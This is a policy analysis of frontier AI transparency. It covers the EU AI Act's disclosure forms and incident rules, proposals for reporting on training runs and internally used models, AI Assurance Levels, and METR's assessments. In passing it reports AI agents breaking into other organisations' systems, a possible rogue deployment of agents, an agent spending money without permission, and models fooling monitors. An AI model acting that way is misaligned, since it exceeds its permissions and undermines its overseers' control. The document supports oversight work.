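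The Code's Transparency chapter includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities, customers, or some combination of them. Suppose a developer trains a model with 300 billion parameters (its learned numbers) on 16 trillion tokens, using 2.9 × 10^25 operations. The form would divide the information like this:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Firms that build on the model |
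|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.9 × 10^25 operations | 10^25 operations | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | 1.6 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens | Nothing |
| Origin of the data | Types of source, plus about 300 words on how the developer obtained and selected the data | Same as the AI Office | Types of source, such as web crawling or user data |
| Processing of the data | About 300 words on cleaning and filtering | Same | Same |
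| Architecture | About 20 words, plus about 100 on design choices | Same | The 20-word description |
| Number of parameters | 3.0 × 10^11 | Between 100 and 500 billion | Between 100 and 500 billion |

The AI Office needs the more precise compute figure because it has to decide which models exceed 10^25 operations. Rounded to an order of magnitude, 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.9 × 10^25 both become 10^25. National authorities don't make that decision, so they can work with a less precise figure.

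Rounding still protects the developer's information fairly well even if a reader combines the figures. A common estimate of the compute used to train a standard language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Using this formula, a national authority would calculate between 1.2 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 operations for this model. That is not much more than it already knew, and it still couldn't determine the developer's exact balance of model size and data.

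Customers get some items that regulators don't, such as the hardware and software they need to run the model. But the form has no field for test results, which Article 53 requires in the documentation for regulators. Article 53 also requires that customers get a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, yet a hospital supplier could receive a complete form and still not know how often the model gives made-up drug doses. The form also gives customers only a range for the number of parameters, although the European Commission's *Annex XII* lists "the architecture and number of parameters" as part of the minimum they should receive.

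Developers must give customers their part of the form without waiting for a request. Regulators receive theirs only when the AI Office asks, so a developer can comply for years without any official reading its form. The Office may ask on its own initiative or for a national authority, and only for items strictly necessary for its task.

A customer that doesn't receive its documents can complain to the Commission. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially but does not accept anonymous ones (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). A small firm may hesitate to complain about a supplier it can't easily replace. People who work with a developer can report violations anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

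### The public summary of training content

The form has no column for the public. Every developer instead gives the public a summary of its training content, which follows a template from the AI Office. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad in scope without being technically detailed, so that copyright holders can use it and developers can keep their trade secrets.

The template divides the data by source: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else. Developers name the large public datasets but can describe private ones more generally. For crawled websites, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content collected, though smaller companies can list fewer.

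This compromise only partly answers the novelist who wants to know whether her books are in the training data. If the developer took a lot of text from a site that hosts pirated novels, she should find the site on the list. She will not find her own titles, and a site that supplied only a few books may not appear. The template shows a competitor which websites supplied the most text, but not how the developer filtered the text or how often the developer used each source during training. Those details are probably worth more to a competitor than a list of well-known websites.

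Open-source developers must also publish the summary. The Act exempts them from preparing the documents for regulators and customers if they release the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had so far published only cursory information about their training data, or none.

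### More reports for models with systemic risk

Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also test their models, including with adversarial testing, and assess and reduce risks from the models' development and use. They must protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the text.

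The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns this into two main documents, a safety framework for the company and a report on each model's risks and safeguards. Signatories send both to the AI Office unprompted, which partly makes up for the form's weakness. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove passages that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The developer makes the first judgement about what is necessary, so publication is much less certain than disclosure to the regulator.

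According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. The first report can be limited to what the developer knows at the time, but it must note what is missing.

The five-day rule seems to cover the attack on Hugging Face, which a California official said was below his state's threshold. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the Act. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the law, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. Both accounts could be true if the notice came after the post, or if the AI Office received it and told nobody in Parliament.

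Legal experts also disagree on whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Euronews reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Article 55 refers to development, which suggests that the Act covers risks from testing. But the Act regulates developers that put models on the EU market, and one of the two models in the attack was unreleased. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48.

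### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

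A company that stays out is still bound by the Act, but outsiders have a harder time knowing what to expect from it. They can read the form to see what OpenAI has agreed to document, but they have no comparable list for xAI.

### What the Commission has asked for

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and fine developers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% would be €600 million.

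The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August.

One set of questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies and was about copyright and missing summaries of training data. According to Mondaq, these companies had neither published detailed summaries nor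 joined informal talks with the AI Office.

The Commission did not name the recipients of its requests, although Arab48 reports that they included Chinese companies. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

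The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. It did so after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Euronews, as relayed by Bot Mutiny. Both companies are among the more open frontier developers, so this is a good argument for a legal power to request information. But nobody outside the Commission and the companies knows what the first documents lacked or whether the answers supplied it.

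The Commission is building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself rather than rely on answers alone, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays the German technology site Heise. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a finding that any developer had broken these rules.

### Objections from developers and from their critics

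Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. This was a reason not to sign the Code, and the Act lets companies comply in other ways. It is a less convincing objection to the disclosure form, because most of the form's items come from the Act's annexes, and in places the form requires less than the law.

Google signed but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow AI development in Europe. The Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, with exceptions already in EU law, such as for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. This duty can't prevent every leak or theft. Giving exact figures to one office and rounded ones to the national authorities adds some protection, because fewer people hold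 the exact figures.

Developers can also use secrecy as an excuse to withhold information, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that trade-secret claims can make the Act harder to enforce. This is a bigger problem for customers than for regulators, because Article 53 explicitly lets developers protect trade secrets when they inform customers. Article 78 restricts what officials do with information they receive, but does not entitle a developer to refuse a request.

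Civil society groups mostly want the Commission to use the powers it has. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement. The missing training summaries support their case, because a year after the duty to publish them began, the Commission still had to ask dozens of companies about copyright and training data.

Even with enforcement, the public would not see the order of magnitude of a model's training compute, which would help people work out whether the stricter rules apply. The form already contains a rounded figure for national authorities, and publishing that figure would reveal very little to competitors.

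## Disclosure before release: training runs and internal models

Most public documents about a frontier model appear when its developer releases it. SB 53 requires transparency reports by that point, and the law that Anthropic proposed in 2025 would have required a system card when a company deployed a new model or gave an existing one a substantial new capability. Release is a convenient trigger because outsiders can see it, but by then the company may have been using the model internally for months.

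Developers sometimes use AI models internally before releasing them. OpenAI, for example, used Codex to debug the training of later versions. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could distort safety research, put exploitable flaws into the company's code or poison the training data of its successors. This harm could occur before release, so a report published at release would come too late to prevent it.

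*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that outsiders' information on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. The early transparency laws do not focus on this automation.

A release trigger also misses a company that never releases anything. Suppose a well-funded laboratory trains a model above SB 53's compute threshold and uses it only for its own research. It does not have to publish a transparency report, because it has deployed nothing. If its revenue is below $500 million, it does not have to send the state quarterly summaries of risk from internal use either.

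### Two proposals from 2024

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* was an early proposal for getting information out of the companies sooner. Developers would report safety-critical information to governments and to each other, and independent experts would receive the key points and advise both. When one developer found a risk, the others could retest their own models and update their safeguards.

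That October, a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher published a shorter list. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, but they shared a worry that companies could build systems of world-changing capability more or less in secret. Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) sets out their four measures, which could be laws or voluntary commitments:

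- A developer tells the public when it first observes a major new capability in a model. It does not have to reveal how it got there, and a government institute could publish the news without naming the company.
- It publishes the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec.
- It publishes its safety case, with redactions. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators would not have to approve it.
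- Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks get legal protection.

The published training goals matter for alignment commitments because without them users cannot tell whether a strange behaviour is a fault or something the developer wanted. The capability notice is more unusual because it would reach the public while a model was still in development. However, each company's own safety plan would determine what counts as a major capability, so a company with a vague plan might never have to send a notice. The notice would also provide little anonymity. If only five companies could have reached the capability, each of the four that did not send the notice could rule itself out and narrow the sender to four companies, or fewer if it followed the industry closely.

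### What to share before a training run

The Seoul commitments of 2024 mention assessing risks "before and during training", but they do not list what a company should tell anyone at that stage. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests eight items:

| Information | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Safety institutes can reserve staff to test the model |
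| Expected training compute | Governments can see whether the model will cross a legal threshold |
| Description of the training data | Experts can look for warning signs, such as a lot of biological sequence data |
| Expected capabilities, and whether they approach a risk threshold | Governments can prepare, and can later compare the forecast with the result |
| Plans to monitor the model during training | Readers can judge whether the company would notice a surprise |
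| Location, owner, energy source and size of the computing cluster | Governments know where large training runs take place and who is responsible |
| Physical, personnel and cyber security | Security agencies can see where a company needs help |
| Who will test the model, with what support and for how long | Anyone can check afterwards whether the tests happened as planned |

Belfield specifies what companies should disclose more clearly than who should receive it. On security, he proposes that a company tell the public whether its protection is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its home government which of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND it has reached and how. For dates, compute, data, expected capabilities and the cluster, he describes the commercial objections to disclosure and its public benefits and concludes that somebody must weigh them,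 but does not do so himself.

The items are more useful together because governments can check them against each other. Suppose a company plans to use 100,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The run would take about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. If the company had reported an expected 5 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold, an official would have good reason to ask about the discrepancy. The explanation might be innocent, such as other projects sharing the same chips. A company could pass the check by falsifying every figure consistently, but those figures would also have to be consistent with a data center that is visible from space.

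Belfield points out that the largest clusters are becoming obvious and that satellite images can show their power supply. This also weakens the argument for keeping a cluster's location secret because publishing it might help attackers. He expects the paperwork to cost a tiny fraction of what the training run costs, since companies must already know when, where and how they will train.

A notice given before training is only a forecast. Belfield acknowledges that capabilities can surprise developers mid-run, and his list does not cover the tasks staff give the model after training.

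### What to report about internal models

Charnock and colleagues cover that later stage. They define an internally deployed model as one that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", which materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. These tasks include writing training code, generating training data, running evaluations and doing safety research.

Earlier papers counted only models that nobody outside the company could use. Under that definition, a model would drop out of the reports on the day of its public release, even if it was still writing the training code for its successor. Charnock and colleagues still count such a model, and use "unreleased models" for those that few or no people outside the developer can use.

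Their definition may also leave a gap, because it includes models that run evaluations but does not clearly include models being evaluated. OpenAI's agents were being evaluated when they attacked Hugging Face, so the unreleased model involved might have met the definition only if staff also used it for privileged work.

The paper proposes 15 questions in four categories. These are some of them, with the main worry about answering each kind:

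| Category | Sample questions | What the answers might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones? What share of the computing power for running models in-house goes to them? | Research strategy, or a new model long before its release |
| Usage | What tasks do they perform? Do they work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? | Proprietary methods, or weak supervision |
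| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place? Has the company tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors? | Ways around the safeguards |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden? Who has access? | Poor internal rules |

Because 15 answers may be too much to expect at first, Charnock and colleagues pick four that they think offer a lot of benefit for little burden or risk:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
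2. How, broadly, do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
3. What safety mitigations does it apply to internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to its training pipeline does a human expert review, and by what methods?

They argue that developers already prepare much of this. Anthropic, for instance, promises in its policy to produce Risk Reports on internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public ones. The question about human review seems the most useful of the four, because the answer is a number that an auditor could compare with the company's records. But that number can make review look more thorough than it is. If six reviewers each work eight hours and together approve 900 changes a day, the company can truthfully report 100% human review even though each change gets about three minutes.

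The answers would go into two reports: a general one for the public, redacted where even that was too sensitive, and a detailed, confidential one for regulators and outside evaluators. For example, the public report might mention that models help with coding and generate training data, while the confidential one would identify the specific pipelines and how much autonomy the models have in them.

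Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape a model's behaviour, from safeguards, which catch violations. A description of how a company trains its model to follow written principles will rarely help anyone attack the model, but a description of the company's monitoring system might. Companies could therefore publish more about how they keep their alignment commitments than about their monitors. But the researchers leave the exact split to developers until the risks are clearer, which lets the companies most tempted to hide something do so.

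### Every 90 days, or sooner

An internal model has no release date, and its developer may retrain it, connect it to new tools and give it new work every week. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose a report every 90 days or whenever a developer significantly changes how it uses its models internally, whichever comes first. They prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because a system card covers the work behind one product and could leave out everything else that internal models do.

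A fixed reporting date is easy to enforce. Reports triggered by a significant change can contain more urgent news, but outsiders have to rely on the developer to notice the change and admit that it matters.

Charnock and colleagues do not settle what "significant" means. They discuss a suggestion from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that a developer should update its report whenever something invalidates its published safety case. The length of the update would depend on how much the capabilities or risks had grown, so a quarter with little change might need only a page. Charnock and colleagues would also have the developer update its report for any new kind of privileged task, even if the developer thinks its old safety case covers it.

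This is a better rule than leaving the word undefined, but it rewards vagueness. A company that writes "our experts review at least 80% of changes to training code" has to report when the share drops to 78%. One that writes "our review process is adequate" can let the share drop much further and maintain that nothing has changed. The rule would work better if someone other than the developer first checked that the safety case was specific enough to be proved wrong.

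### Telling the government how AI builds AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group whose October 2026 proposal DiMolfetta reported, had set out a scheme of this kind that August in its blueprint *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). The blueprint takes its timetable from the reports that listed American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research, and again within four business days of discovering a material change.

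The blueprint would cover companies that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because it uses spending instead of revenue, it would include well-funded laboratories with no product, to which most of SB 53 does not apply.

Each filing would centre on figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous research. The company's own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours saved, would only supplement these. To show that human oversight was meaningful, the filing would also have to show that people can and do step in before the company uses an AI system's output, that they have enough information, that the review rules give them real control, and that the work doesn't arrive too fast to assess, which would expose reviews that last only three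 minutes.

Almost everything in the filings would stay confidential. The public would get summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, plus a yearly government report that combines the companies' figures. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the government needs the quarterly figures to settle whether automated research leads to runaway progress or stalls. That is a fair reason to require them. But the public also has a stake in the answer, and combined figures could hide one company that was far ahead of the rest.

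The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* also recommends that companies share information on these trends publicly and that Congress require them by law to disclose how they manage the risks. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI's June blueprint calls for independent assessments that give policymakers "ongoing visibility" into AI systems' progress towards improving themselves.

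Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, went further on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he outlined a law requiring risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Such a wait would give disclosure a natural deadline. A regulator that received the assessment on the first day would have two or three months to object before the model started work on its successor.

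None of this is law yet. President Trump's AI task force has 120 days from 4 October to make recommendations, and its head, Jay Clayton, has said it is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). His remarks were mainly about incidents, and a rule limited to incidents would not cover routine internal use.

### Six months at an invented company

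In this hypothetical example, a company called Cedar publishes a regular report on its internal models on 4 January 2027 and then begins work on a new model, C5.

| Date | Event | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January | Cedar starts to train C5 | Belfield: notice before this date. Charnock and colleagues: none, because nobody is using C5 yet |
| 8 February | Engineers use an early version of C5 to debug its own training | Charnock and colleagues: yes, because this is a new privileged task for an internal model. The 90 days start again |
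| 22 March | C5 becomes 20% faster, with the same tasks and safeguards | None |
| 22 March to 9 May | The share of code changes that experts review falls by four points a week, from 90% to 62% | Depends on the safety case |
| 9 May | 90 days have passed since the last report | Charnock and colleagues: regular report, which shows the fall |
| 1 June | Cedar lets C5 change the next model's training code without approval | Charnock and colleagues: yes. Americans for Responsible Innovation: filing within four business days |
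| 28 June | Cedar releases C5 | Release-only policy: first report |

Under a release-only policy, outsiders hear nothing until 140 days after C5 starts working on its own training. By then, C5 has also been changing its successor's code for four weeks.

The slow fall in human review is the hardest case. No single week's drop looks significant, yet by May experts are skipping more than a third of the changes. If Cedar had committed in its safety case to reviewing at least 80% of changes, it would have had to report by 12 April, when the share reached 78%. With a vaguer commitment, the fall would have stayed hidden until the regular report in May. The 90-day limit is therefore worth keeping even if someone finds a good definition of significant change.

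For the decision of 1 June, the public report could state that C5 now makes some changes to training code without prior approval. The regulator would need to know which parts of the code C5 changes, how many changes it makes, and what happens when a monitor flags one.

### Can outsiders verify the reports?

Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate the risks of a model that nobody else can examine. Customers can try a released model and notice when it behaves differently from its system card, but they can't check an internal model this way.

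The researchers reply that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because SB 53 makes them publish a framework and a written record can embarrass them later. This is their least convincing argument, because a record embarrasses a company only if the truth comes out, and a company hiding a dangerous practice from a regulator would have a strong incentive to mislead. Their better answer is outside access. They note that four developers let METR examine their most capable internal models in early 2026.

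The August blueprint relies on government powers instead. Companies would have to keep their records, and the regulator could examine them or send an accredited inspector if a filing looked wrong. Knowingly false statements would bring penalties. These powers would make lying riskier, but an inspector would still need to know which records to ask for.

### Would the reports help rivals?

A report on internal models could reveal a company's plans. If it describes how a new internal model relates to the public ones, competitors may learn that a large training run has finished and could bring their own launches forward. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving this information to regulators and auditors first and publishing it after a short delay.

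They also cite what companies already disclose voluntarily. Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing it, and reported that staff using a preview version were four times as productive on average. These examples show that some disclosure is feasible, but both also made the company look good, and a company would be much less eager to publish the share of its code that nobody reviewed.

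The concern that disclosure could speed up the race between developers is harder to answer. Charnock and colleagues warn that rivals might speed up after seeing a shift towards internal research, but they consider the overall risk minimal because better oversight would accompany the reports. But overseeing one company's safety practices doesn't stop another from reacting to its progress. Confidential filings are a stronger protection and suit figures on computing power, but not the capability notice that the Foundation for American Innovation wants, which would inform the public and every rival at the same time. A government could receive the notice first and publish it later, but the public would then have less time to respond.

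Reporting duties might also discourage companies from looking for problems. A team that expects to publish whatever it finds may decide not to test whether its model can fool the monitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidential reviews for this reason, and under the August blueprint no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. That protection is sensible, provided the regulator can still act on the danger the company discloses.

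## Graded outside assessment: AI Assurance Levels and METR's Frontier Risk Report

A third-party assessor can study records that a company could not safely publish, including those on its internal models, and then publish its conclusions. For example, an assessor that tested a company's monitoring system could tell the public that the system caught 46 of 50 simulated attacks, and tell only the company how the other four got through.

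Readers of such a report also need to know how thorough the assessment was, which they cannot judge from a favourable verdict alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale that auditors could use to report this. Several of its 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already do this kind of assessment and would benefit if demand for it grew.

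### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about a company. It is not a safety grade, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with its reasoning text and with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
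| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, compute records, past incidents, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, and authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
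| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose a company claims it did only one large training run last year. At AAL-1, the auditor would mostly take the company's word for it. At AAL-2, the auditor would compare the claim with a sample of the company's compute records, but could miss a run on a cluster outside the sample.

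An AAL-3 auditor would try to account for all the company's computing power. If its chips could have performed 9 × 10^26 operations, the declared run used 5 × 10^26 and customers used 3 × 10^26, the auditor would ask what happened to the remaining 10^26. The company could still deceive the auditor by falsifying the logs, so at AAL-4 the auditor would check the hardware itself and visit the data centres at short notice.

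The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for an auditor's wrong conclusion about a whole company based on one part of it. An auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled but never hear about an internal research model with far wider permissions. A company might loosen a filter the week after the audit, or guard its public service well while leaving the model's weights easy to steal. An AAL-1 audit rules out few of these errors. At higher levels, auditors examine more systems and keep monitoring them after the first verdict. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the assumptions behind every finding, and want the finding to lapse when one of them stops being true.

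They recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They suggest, for example, that "most advanced" could cover any company that in the past year has produced a system within three months of the state of the art at the time. The public would get a summary or redacted report, and the company's board, executives and in some cases a regulator would get the full text.

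AAL-4 is not yet possible. It needs logs that a company cannot alter unnoticed, reliable ways to confirm what a chip has been computing, and auditors with enough official backing to see national security information. It also needs a way to let auditors work on valuable models without leaking them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one technique that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small systems that no customer uses. Brundage and colleagues also consider AAL-3 very difficult today, and their dates for both levels assume that significant investment begins soon. They want AAL-4 mainly for when neither side trusts the other, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping to shared AI safety standards.

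### METR's pilot with four companies

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May, describes how this worked:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought.
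2. Each company supplied non-public information, largely in reply to METR's questions, about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.
5. METR wrote one public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the text.

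The last step was new, since earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval. In the pilot, METR also assessed each company's internal use of AI as a whole instead of one model at its release. It designed the pilot to be repeatable on a schedule, much as Charnock and colleagues propose for companies' own reports.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it robust against a determined effort to stop it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the wider access let METR set an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

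### What the redaction statement tells readers

METR states at the top of its report that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is valuable because METR read the removed material. Without this statement, readers could only guess whether a company had used a vague passage to hide something trivial or alarming.

The statement covers only redactions of information that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and METR calls this judgement subjective. Companies also removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not note those removals.

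Hypothetically, a company might remove the name of an internal tool and an account of an agent that spent $40,000 without permission. If METR already had a dozen similar incidents from public sources, its conclusion about the industry would stay the same and METR would not add a note. But the removal of the spending incident would be very important to a reader who wanted to know about that company.

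Companies could also ask METR to anonymize their information, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. As a result, the report is much better evidence about the industry than about any one company. This seriously limits its use for checking alignment commitments, since individual companies make them.

METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this led it to set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and sometimes to leave out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Leaving out a claim it could not defend is ordinary caution, but an assessor with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry about offending the company.

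### Asking for information one question at a time

Ajeya Cotra, who ran the process at METR, described it in an essay on her blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to structure its argument about risk before it saw the evidence, because it needed that argument to design its questions. Every question had to be obviously connected to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR could ask about specific worries but could not ask a company to "describe your training process in detail" and then follow up on whatever looked odd.

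The replies then went up the chain of command. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed them, and METR received what Cotra calls a "Very Official Response". A friend compared the process to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

Confidentiality protected the companies' information, but it probably also made METR's analysis worse. For months, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the information. David Rein, who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring system, had to hide what he knew in meetings with his own manager. After the redactions, METR could talk to more people, who raised many considerations that the small group had missed.

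An assessor that has to ask for each item will mostly learn about dangers it already suspects. The European Commission's requests for information have the same problem, because a fine for a false answer doesn't help an official who didn't think to ask the right question.

METR asked whether any of the four companies used model designs that let a model think in a form people cannot read, and all four stated that they did not. An engineer's casual remark might have been more informative, but a company would find it harder to disown an official answer that later proved false.

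Cotra would prefer that outside researchers see nearly everything a company's own researchers can see. She thinks this is unlikely, but hopes that embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company, will provide much of the benefit.

### Where the pilot falls on the scale

METR's summary of the pilot does not use the AI Assurance Levels. The placements in this table are illustrative, and neither METR nor Brundage and colleagues made them.

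| Feature | METR's pilot | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A one-month assessment window, with publication about two months later | AAL-1 |
| Access to models | The most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought | AAL-1 |
| Scope | Each company's internal use of AI, but for one kind of risk | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| Information about the company | Mostly the company's own answers | AAL-1 |
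| Direct tests of safeguards | Three weeks inside Anthropic, on part of its monitoring | AAL-2, for that part of one company |

Overall, the pilot looks like an AAL-1 assessment with unusually broad scope. METR ran its own tests on the models, so its findings on capabilities do not depend much on trusting the companies. But it had to rely far more on them for information about what happened during training.

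Assurance levels matter for one of the most common alignment commitments, which is to avoid putting too much training pressure on a model's chain of thought. According to Cotra, many companies have said they intend to avoid this, and several have reported doing it by accident. METR found that monitors could probably work by reading a model's reasoning, but this finding relied partly on companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. An AAL-1 auditor has to accept such a statement. An AAL-2 auditor could check a sample of training logs for evidence that contradicts it, and an AAL-3 auditor could search all the logs. An assessor therefore needs at least AAL-2 to confirm that a company kept the commitment, and a company that broke it by accident might also want to know.

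### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could observe training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

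Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI called for "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications because they feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

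Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators already known to it would control their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

By 15 October Anthropic had moved much closer to its pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-member team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. The team has company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff can share information with the team as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) quotes the terms in Spanish.

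Anthropic has three tiers for outside evaluators, which Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
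| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can demand redactions only in narrow categories the two defined in advance. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These terms are clearly better than those of the pilot, which let a company remove any non-public information about itself. An on-site evaluator can also notice things it did not know to ask about, which addresses Cotra's main complaint.

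The exception for architecture leaves a gap, though. In the pilot, METR used information about the models' architecture to argue that the models could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If Anthropic later changed its models' design in a way that weakened this argument, METR might have to rely on Anthropic to disclose the change.

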